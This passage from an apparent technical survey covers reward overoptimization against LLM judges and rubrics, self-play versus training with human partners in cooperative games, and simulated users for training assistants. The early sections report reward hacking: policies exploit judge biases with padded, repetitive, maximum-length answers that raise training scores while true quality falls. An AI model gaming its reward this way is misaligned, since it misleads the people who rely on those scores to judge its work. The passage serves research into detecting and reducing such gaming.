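Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. R is the change in the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, R rises to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7, drops to 0.98 at d = 5 and returns to 0 at d = 7.4. In general, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

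Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

The fall in true quality requires systematic errors in the score, such as a judge's biases, because random errors would only slow progress. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, and both varied equally, about half of any increase in the score would be real. Under standard assumptions about the noise, quality would never fall as the score rose.

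Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

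The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but being stricter by a constant amount would lower its curve without making it turn downward. The change in the answers also suggests a real loss of quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how quickly the exploitation grows by calculating the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

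Even with a better judge, part of the problem remained. When the panel of three models used the medical rubrics, it preferred answers from the model trained with the strong judge for 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

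Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the rubrics are the cause. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to foresee every way it could be wrong or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel consists of models, not people. Still, language models tend to favor long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones is hard to attribute to that bias.

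### Remedies and their results

One remedy is to use more than one judge during training. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second, independent assessment of each response to determine how much to rely on the training judge's score. A separate judge scored the resulting model at 0.317, compared with 0.271 for ordinary GRPO, while the training judge scored it slightly lower, at 0.549 compared with 0.564. Choosing between the models by the training judge's score alone would therefore have favored ordinary GRPO, which the separate judge rated lower.

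Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, needs no extra judge. At each step, the training program ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer pays off every time. All attempts at the same question face the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison within the group fair. The stronger judge gave these scores to the 8-billion-parameter models:

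| Test | Criteria used in training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half, at random | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half, at random | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score. A developer who had stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have had a model about ten points better than the late average with dropout. Early stopping therefore looks at least as valuable, provided that the developer can tell when to stop. (Picking the best of many scores makes the peak look slightly better than it is.)

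The training judge's score is little help in finding when performance peaks. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Scores from a separate evaluation judge can show the peak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but Yang and colleagues used it only for occasional tests, not for every attempt.

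Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model works much like early stopping. The policy stops sooner on the same curve, but the curve gets no better. Tu and colleagues suggest treating it as another warning sign when the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

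Early stopping can't repair an incomplete rubric. In the run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric score kept improving almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop early, although the same panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubrics. *CARE* (2026) proposes revising rubrics during training, by rewriting criteria that the policy has learned to exploit and adding criteria for bad habits that appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts. For the coffee machine, either approach might add a criterion against asking for photos twice, but only after a person or a model has noticed the problem.

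### Good transcripts and good outcomes

Even a judge that made no mistakes would have only the transcript to grade. The customer wants a working coffee machine by Saturday. Reply B promises one on Friday, and it would get the same marks even if the warehouse had none left. A company could also check the delivery record, but many outcomes leave no such record. A judge can tell whether a tutor explained common denominators clearly and asked good questions, but not whether the student will be able to add fractions next month. The doctors' criteria in HealthBench likewise describe a good reply, but the patient may misunderstand or ignore the advice. A reference answer in RLPR has the same limit, since it records what an expert would write and not what the advice led to.

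A developer could train a reward model to predict the eventual outcome, for example from old tutoring transcripts and the students' later test results. This would bring the score closer to the real aim. But the reward model would have learned from students' responses to earlier tutors, and a new policy could learn to give replies that the reward model wrongly predicts will help. Other rewards use the person's reaction, such as a simulated user's rating or a real user's clicks and accepted edits, but these reactions usually come long before the outcome.

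## Self-play and human partners in games

When an AI tutor fails with real students, the cause may be the reward or the partners it trained with. Researchers can separate these causes in games because the score is exact. If a program plays well with one partner and badly with another under the same rules, the partner accounts for the difference. Researchers therefore first used games to isolate the difficulty of working with people, mostly between 2019 and 2022.

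### Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

Self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself as AlphaZero did, works best in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses σ. The best result the player can guarantee is

v = max over π of [min over σ of u(π, σ)]

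The inner minimum is a policy's score against its most damaging opponent, and the outer maximum is the highest such score any policy can achieve. A policy π* that achieves this maximum, v, scores at least v on average against every opponent. If the game favors neither side, v is zero, so π* doesn't lose on average to anyone. When both players use such policies, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

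Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Training only approximates an equilibrium in chess or Go, but the theory explains why a program can prepare for human opponents without playing against any.

The equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, but it may not win by as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time. This breaks even on average against a person who always plays rock, although playing paper every time would win.

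A human's mistake helps a program that is competing against them but hurts one that shares their score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch where it expects 3 points against perfect play, and gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

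The guarantee also fails with three or more players, because two of them can work together against a third. Self-play has still succeeded in six-player poker, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as highly adversarial.

### Choosing left or right

Two people walk toward each other in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. Let p be the probability that a policy goes right. Its average score with a copy of itself is

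J(p) = p² + (1 − p)²

The slope of this function is 4p − 2. It is zero at p = 0.5, but any chance deviation from that point grows during training. A policy at 0.51 moves toward always going right and one at 0.49 moves toward always going left, and both end training with a perfect score.

If a policy goes right with probability p and a person goes right with probability q, their average score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A policy that has learned to always go right scores 1 with a person who always goes right and 0 with a person who always goes left. More self-play can't fix this, because the policy already gets the highest possible score with its copy, and the problem can't be detected from that score.

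"Both right" and "both left" are each an equilibrium, but the players collide if one follows the first and the other follows the second. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, since a player's strategy from one equilibrium still earns v against an opponent's strategy from another. In cooperative games, the players need to share a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if everyone makes it. If a task involves ten independent choices like the one in the corridor, two separately trained policies agree on all of them with probability 1 in 1,024. Language involves far more such choices, and Bakhtin and colleagues argue that programs trained from scratch in a cooperative game with an open channel for messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

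A policy could instead observe which way the person leans and follow. Self-play does little to teach this behavior, because the policy's copy always goes the same way.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup. They can easily get in each other's way, and in one of the five kitchens neither can make a soup alone.

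For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a policy to imitate them. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this policy as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that learned together.

Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, it and a person did better than two people playing together.

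The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go around in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around such habits, which would explain why the human-trained agent had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation.

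The imitation was crude and sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers programmed it to make a random move when that happened. An erratic partner might also have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the population was supposed to make agents more robust and didn't solve the problem, but they couldn't rule it out.

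In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) showed that varied training partners could help a great deal. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values, so that each could settle on its own conventions. The team saved every agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end, which produced 96 partners ranging from untrained to expert. In a method the team calls Fictitious Co-Play, a new agent then trained with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

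The partially trained partners turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game with partners that the agent had not met in training:

| New partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. They served more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with an imitation of people. They also preferred it as a partner to each of the others. But the imitation of people had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. The experiment shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a small amount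 of human data, but not how it would compare with using a lot of human data.

Strouse and colleagues warn that 32 agents may be too few for more complex games, and that their method assumes a known, fixed reward. A person may want something else. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the human cook prefers tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless. People also pursue the same goal in different ways. The 25 people in a study from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) followed several conventions in the same kitchen.

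### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each color, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends if they play three cards wrongly. A hint may only point out which cards have a certain color or number, so regular players develop conventions about what else a hint means.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of a strong self-play program, using different random starts and network designs. The versions averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one mismatched pair, a program used a hint about the fifth color as a signal to discard the first card, but its partner treated the hint as a signal to play the second card.

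Their remedy, other-play, uses the fact that the colors are interchangeable. In every training game, each player sees the colors under its own random relabeling. A convention such as "blue means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as red. Formally, the policy maximizes its average score with relabeled copies of itself,

E[J(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged.

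In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11. An agent trained by other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both players can single out.

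In Hanabi, other-play made separately trained programs much more compatible. The researchers also tried an extra training task, predicting whether a card was ready to play or discard:

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

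Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. With the other-play program, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games. With the self-play program, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 percent. When different people played the same deck with the two programs, the other-play program did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

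The self-play program in this test had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random start, so compatibility between closely related programs was a poor guide to how it would do with people. Other-play also can't help in the corridor, because only what people do distinguishes left from right. Every policy there averages 0.5 with its relabeled copies.

### Rewarding human-like play

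Human-regularized learning brings in that missing information. Developers first train a policy τ to imitate people, and then have each player in self-play maximize

(average reward) − λ × KL(π, τ)

where λ sets the price of moving away from τ, as measured by the KL divergence. For given behavior by the other players, the best policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

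Here Q(a) is the average reward for action a. The policy chooses between two equally good actions in the same proportion as people do, but it departs from human habits when doing so earns enough extra reward.

Suppose 90 percent of people keep right in the corridor, and self-play starts with a partner that is equally likely to go either way. Both directions are worth 0.5, so the penalty alone determines the policy, which goes right 90 percent of the time, as people do. In the next round its partner is a copy of this policy, so right is worth 0.9 and left 0.1. With λ = 0.1, this difference in reward raises the odds of going right to 9 × e⁸, or about 27,000 to 1.

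The result depends on λ and on where training starts. If the copy already always goes left, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 still goes left, with odds of about 2,400 to 1. With λ = 1, the policy goes right 77 percent of the time in the next round and more often after that.

### Diplomacy

Bakhtin and colleagues applied this method to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players write their moves in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, so doing well nearly always requires allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

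DORA, an earlier self-play program that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself. Starting self-play from a model trained to imitate people helped, but without a penalty for departing from human play, the program drifted away from it as training continued.

The new program, Diplodocus, assumes that people vary in how closely they follow typical human play, so it models the other players with a range of λ values. For its own moves it uses a small λ, which gives it more freedom to seek reward. The team trained two versions and entered them in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to do well against a fixed imitation of people, much like Carroll's agent. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player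 was the program. With seven players, an average result is about 14 percent:

| Program | Average score with other programs | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition. Each program played 50 games with people, so the scores from those games have standard errors of 3 or 4 points. Diplodocus's score is clearly different from DORA's, but not from BRBot's or those of the best people. The games between programs have standard errors of only 1 point, so they give better evidence that human-regularized self-play improves on training against a fixed imitation.

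Cicero, also from Meta, played the full game with private conversations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on 12.9 million messages from human games. A separate planning system used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters removed many messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

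In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero was strikingly successful with people, but reinforcement learning trained only the part of it that valued positions and chose moves. The language model learned to write by imitation, because simulating conversations in self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Cicero also didn't plan how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was much weaker at persuasion and deception.

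### Recent work on unfamiliar partners

Newer methods try to identify the kind of partner an agent is playing with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that infers its partner's strategy during the game. In a study using a cooking game, with data from 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of two leading alternatives. People also trusted TALENTS more than one of those alternatives, an agent trained with a population of partners.

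Other researchers have worked on the partners that agents train with. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposed an agent to varied, imperfect partners and tested it with 40 people in Overcooked. The agent generally scored lower with people than with other programs, which the paper attributes to people's differing experience with the game. *PopGen* (2026) describes varied partner behaviors in words, then turns the descriptions into working agents. Training with these partners improved cooperation with new artificial partners in all four environments tested, but the method has not yet been tested with people. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the environment as well as the partner, since a real assistant will meet new people in new situations. Their method outperformed the alternatives they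 compared it with.

### Language models as partners

Parts of this work have carried over to language models. RLHF uses a penalty of the same form as human-regularized learning, but the penalty normally keeps only the assistant close to its starting model. In Diplodocus, the penalty applied to every player in self-play, so the program also trained with human-like partners.

Self-play may be safer for a language model, which starts with human language and many human conventions. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found that training a model on its own successful games raised its scores in both cooperative and partly competitive games. Nearly all of the gain came from completing more games, and little came from better strategy or negotiation. The paper suggests that ten rounds of training may have been too few for the model to overspecialize in playing with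 itself.

Pretraining doesn't give language models a shared convention for every situation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested them in a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob guesses and is equally likely to read the light either way, signaling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Signaling is better only if there is more than a 75 percent chance that Bob shares Alice's convention.

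Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, it wrote that neither convention had a better basis than the other but signaled anyway, and GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean the dog. Some much smaller models correctly removed the wall. Greater ability didn't reliably help in newer models either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

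A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but it also made them too cautious to build conventions in games where partners could have done so as they played. These tests paired models with other models, and the instruction changed only the prompt. Hayler and colleagues leave combining methods such as other-play with GRPO to future work.

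## Training against simulated users

Carroll's cooking agent trained with a program that imitated human cooks. A customer service assistant needs a training partner it can talk to, and developers now usually have a language model simulate the customer. They can replay these conversations, and the assistant's mistakes during training don't affect real customers.

### Rule-based simulators

Simulated users are older than language models. In the 2000s, researchers who used reinforcement learning to train telephone information systems also needed more conversations than callers could provide. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann et al., 2007) describes a simulated caller that follows rules. The caller's goal consists of constraints, such as a bar in the town center that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's name and phone number. From this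 goal, the program fills an agenda, a stack of things the caller still has to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn, the program takes one or more items off the top for the caller to say. If the telephone system asks about prices, the program adds an answer to the top of the stack, and if the system has understood "wine" instead of "beer", the program adds a correction there.

This caller keeps to its goal, and a developer can trace every reply to a rule. But it communicates in codes that stand for meanings, such as inform(drinks = beer), and can't handle anything outside its rules. A language model can reply to any sentence but may not stick to its goal. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off for simulated environments in general, where free text is easy for a language model to produce but does little to keep the simulated world consistent.

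### A shoe exchange

Many training environments now resemble *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service assistants for airlines and shops. According to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, a language model plays a customer by following an instruction that describes the customer's goal. The assistant has to resolve the request in conversation, using software tools and obeying the company's rules.

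Suppose an online shop wants to train its assistant this way. In one scenario, the simulator is instructed to play Dana, who bought blue running shoes in size 8, finds them too tight and wants the same shoes in size 9. She is busy, writes short messages and gives the new size only if asked. The assistant has the shop's rules, a copy of the order database, and tools for looking up an order, checking stock and entering an exchange, but it can't see the simulator's instructions.

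The simulator opens by writing, as Dana, that the shoes are too small and that she wants to exchange them. The assistant can call a tool, whose result only it sees, or write to Dana. When it writes to Dana, the simulator replies as her, based on her goal, her persona and the conversation so far. This continues until the simulator signals that Dana has finished or the conversation reaches its length limit. A program then compares the database with the one the correct exchange would have produced. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

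In one rollout, the assistant looks up the order and asks which size Dana needs. She answers "9". The assistant checks that the shop has the blue shoes in size 9, asks her to confirm, and enters the exchange. The database matches, so the reward is 1.

In another, the assistant looks up the order, assumes Dana needs half a size more because her shoes are tight, and enters an exchange for size 8.5. It tells her warmly that her new shoes are on their way, and she thanks it. An LLM judge that read only the transcript might give this conversation a good mark, but the reward is 0 because the database contains the wrong size.

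Suppose the training program runs eight rollouts of this scenario. The assistant asks for the size in two of them and guesses in six, and one of the guesses happens to be 9. Three of the eight rollouts earn a reward, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.29 and each failure an advantage of −0.77. The lucky guess gets the same advantage as the two rollouts with a question, but the six guesses average −0.43, so guessing becomes less likely overall. The update covers everything the assistant wrote, including its tool calls, but not Dana's messages, which are part of the environment.

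The scenario determines what the assistant can learn here. If Dana gave her size in the opening message, a question about it would earn no reward.

Errors in the scenarios also affect training. *J-tau* reports that even after revisions, τ-bench contains some tasks that can't be solved and others that have no single fixed answer. In training, an unsolvable task would waste a whole group of rollouts, and the reward for a task with several valid outcomes could penalize a correct one.

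*MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, an extension that adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The assistant can't repair the customer's phone itself, so it has to guide the customer through the steps.

### Responding and scoring

A simulated user can reply to the assistant, score it, or do both. In the shoe exchange, the language model only replies, because the score comes from the database. Most conversations leave no such record, so a language model often provides both the replies and the score.

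*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight practice environments with simulated users. In IntentionGym, the user makes a vague request and the assistant has to find out what is missing. A language model writes the user's reply without seeing the list of missing details. In a separate call, a language model is given the list and records which details the assistant's question covered. The assistant earns 1 point for each important detail and 0.4 for each minor one, and loses 0.2 for each extra detail it asks about in the same question.

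In PersuadeGym, the assistant argues against an opinion that the simulated user holds, and a single model call produces both the user's reply and the user's new position on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of steps moved divided by six, so moving the user from "strongly agree" to "neutral" earns 0.5.

Generating the simulated user's reply and the score in a single call uses less compute and keeps the two consistent. But it rewards the assistant for whatever makes the language model report a change of mind, which could include false claims that a person would question. With separate calls, a developer can improve or replace the scorer without changing the simulated user, though the scorer may still have the biases of any LLM judge.

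### Rewarding turns or whole conversations

One way to give credit to the right parts of a conversation is to score each turn. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for each clarifying question, with one score for using the required format and another from an LLM judge for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Although the model received no reward for completing the task, its success rate on a set of booking conversations rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, slightly above the 44.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

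Scores for single turns arrive quickly, but they depend on what the judge considers a good question. A judge might like a question about where Dana runs, even though her answer doesn't affect the exchange. A reward for the whole conversation would give the assistant no reason to ask that question, but it would also penalize a useful question about her size if the assistant later entered the wrong order number.

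*CollabLLM* (2025) estimates how much a reply contributes to the rest of the conversation. After a candidate reply, the simulator and the assistant play out several possible continuations, and the reply's reward is

average over continuations of R(whole conversation, given the user's goal)

where R is a score for the complete conversation. If three of four continuations succeed after the assistant asks for Dana's size, the question is worth 0.75. If only one of four succeeds after a guess, the guess is worth 0.25. This works only with a replayable conversation, and it multiplies the cost, because every estimate takes several extra conversations.

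*CollabLLM* also reports a test in which 201 people wrote documents with the help of an AI model. The training raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. So at least some of what the model learned from simulated users also helped real ones, in a task where people can judge the result immediately.

### Results from eight environments

Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in five of their environments and kept three for testing. A larger Qwen3 model simulated the users in training, and GPT-4o simulated them in the tests. Each scenario had eight rollouts of up to 16 turns.

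Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated conversations in which GPT-4o had played both sides. Training leveled off early without this step, while scores in some environments more than doubled with it. A policy usually has to succeed some of the time before trial and error can improve it.

The team also compared ways of assigning rewards. Training collapsed when each turn received only its own reward, because most turns earn nothing. In a guessing game, for example, a question that rules out half the possibilities scores zero. The other methods scored the conversation as a whole. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.508 across the eight environments when this score was a simple sum of the rewards, and 0.565 when later rewards were discounted. The smaller model averaged 0.466 and 0.527. On average, giving every turn equal credit worked better than giving some turns more than others.

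Discounting probably helps because it distinguishes between successes. Suppose the model guesses the answer on turn 3 in one rollout and on turn 10 in another. A plain sum scores both rollouts 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. With γ = 0.9, they score 0.81 and 0.39, and training favors the shorter conversation. Lambert expected discounting to matter in this kind of task.

The table compares the untrained 4-billion-parameter model with the same model after imitation and the best version of reinforcement learning:

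| Environment | What the assistant has to do | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Book a trip to suit the user's unstated preferences | 0.14 → 0.51 |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| FunctionGym | Work out a secret rule for numbers | 0.08 → 0.33 |
| TauGym | Serve a customer, as in τ-bench | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| PersuadeGym | Change the user's opinion | 0.40 → 0.46 |
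| IntentionGym (test only) | Clarify a vague request | 1.74 → 1.81 |
| TelepathyGym (test only) | Guess what the user is thinking of | 0.49 → 0.61 |
| SearchGym (test only) | Answer a question by searching | 0.86 → 0.86 |

(IntentionGym adds up points for several details, so its scores can exceed 1.)

The model improved much more in most of the environments it had trained in than in the three new ones. The largest gain among the new ones was in TelepathyGym, where the trained model solved 25 of 41 tasks instead of 20. In TauGym, the closest to ordinary customer service, it still failed four times out of five.

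The researchers also had people play the user in two of the games, and their trained models scored higher than when GPT-4o played the user. In TelepathyGym, the smaller model solved 32 of the 41 tasks. But GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints. This made the task easier with people, so the higher scores don't show how well the training had prepared the models.

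### Conversational versions of checkable tasks

A developer can avoid LLM judges by turning a problem with an answer key into a conversation and still grading against the key. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics and programming problems split into pieces, as in Laban's test. The model replies after each piece, and a program checks its last reply.

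To discourage guessing, the program withholds some of the pieces in a tenth of the rollouts and rewards the model for abstaining, much as ICPO does. Training starts with complete problems, then moves to problems in two pieces and works up to five. It moves to the next stage when the average reward reaches 80 percent of its early value on complete problems.

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 62.6 percent as accurate when it received a problem in pieces as when it received the problem all at once. Training raised this to 75.1 percent. The model also recognized 73.4 percent of incomplete problems, up from 33.5 percent. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set. Accuracy on database queries that arrived in pieces rose from 46.1 to 63.2 percent.

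The share of incomplete problems in training has to be small, as a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed:

| Incomplete problems in training | Accuracy kept when pieces arrive separately | Incomplete problems recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

If too many of the training problems are incomplete, the model learns to abstain on nearly every problem, because abstaining is easier to learn than solving. Training without any incomplete problems makes it slightly worse at noticing missing information, even though it practices on problems presented in pieces.

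Abstaining is also less useful than asking. In these conversations, the simulated user gives the next piece of information whatever the model writes. Dana would wait for a question, so an assistant that only told her it couldn't proceed might never learn her size.

Tack and colleagues built each conversation with changing goals by starting from an ordinary problem, which became the end of the conversation, and working backward. If the original request is for a restaurant in Brooklyn, a language model invents an earlier version, such as a request for one in New York, and perhaps a related task the user might have wanted done first. Stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that" join the parts.

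In a preliminary experiment, fewer than 50 steps of training on mathematics problems in this form raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on changing-goal conversations from 64.0 to 76.0 percent, and on ordinary problems from 94.0 to 95.0 percent. The first gain is large for so little training, but the test conversations came from the same process as the training ones. The simulated users are also mostly scripted, and react even less than Schatzmann's caller, which could at least correct a misunderstanding.

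### Simulated patients

Simulating a medical consultation requires a user who reacts and may be hiding something. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct complete online consultations, with another copy of the model playing the patients. Each consultation could include up to 60 turns of conversation and eight tool calls for tasks such as submitting a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

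A language model wrote the roughly 57,000 cases, which cover 81 conditions. Each patient has a medical history, a personality and a level of effort that determines how much they write. In 5,000 cases, the patient withholds a decisive fact unless the doctor specifically asks about it. Another 2,583 cases are adversarial, though they made up only 2 percent of the training mixture. An adversarial patient might play down the symptoms of a heart attack, blame them on something harmless and refuse to go to the hospital. At the hardest level, the patient keeps this up over several turns and deflects direct questions.

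One simulated patient, Wendi, has swollen lips. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling, but she will mention only "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. In the published rollout, the model first checks that she can breathe and swallow, then asks about her medication and its name. It diagnoses the drug reaction and recommends stopping the drug and going to an emergency department. The simulator makes a small mistake when the model asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs. Wendi answers no, although her case description lists a drink or two on weekends.

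After each consultation, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the transcript and the submitted documents with the true diagnosis in view. The reward is

3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the penalties total at most 3. A consultation that scores 0.8 on every part earns 2.4, but a treatment that is dangerous for this patient subtracts 3 points, leaving −0.6. The model also loses points for consultations longer than 30 turns, because without this penalty it went through exhaustive lists of symptoms. The median length still grew from about 18 to 23 turns as the model learned to ask more questions.

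Liévin and colleagues then compared the trained and untrained models on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Accurate diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
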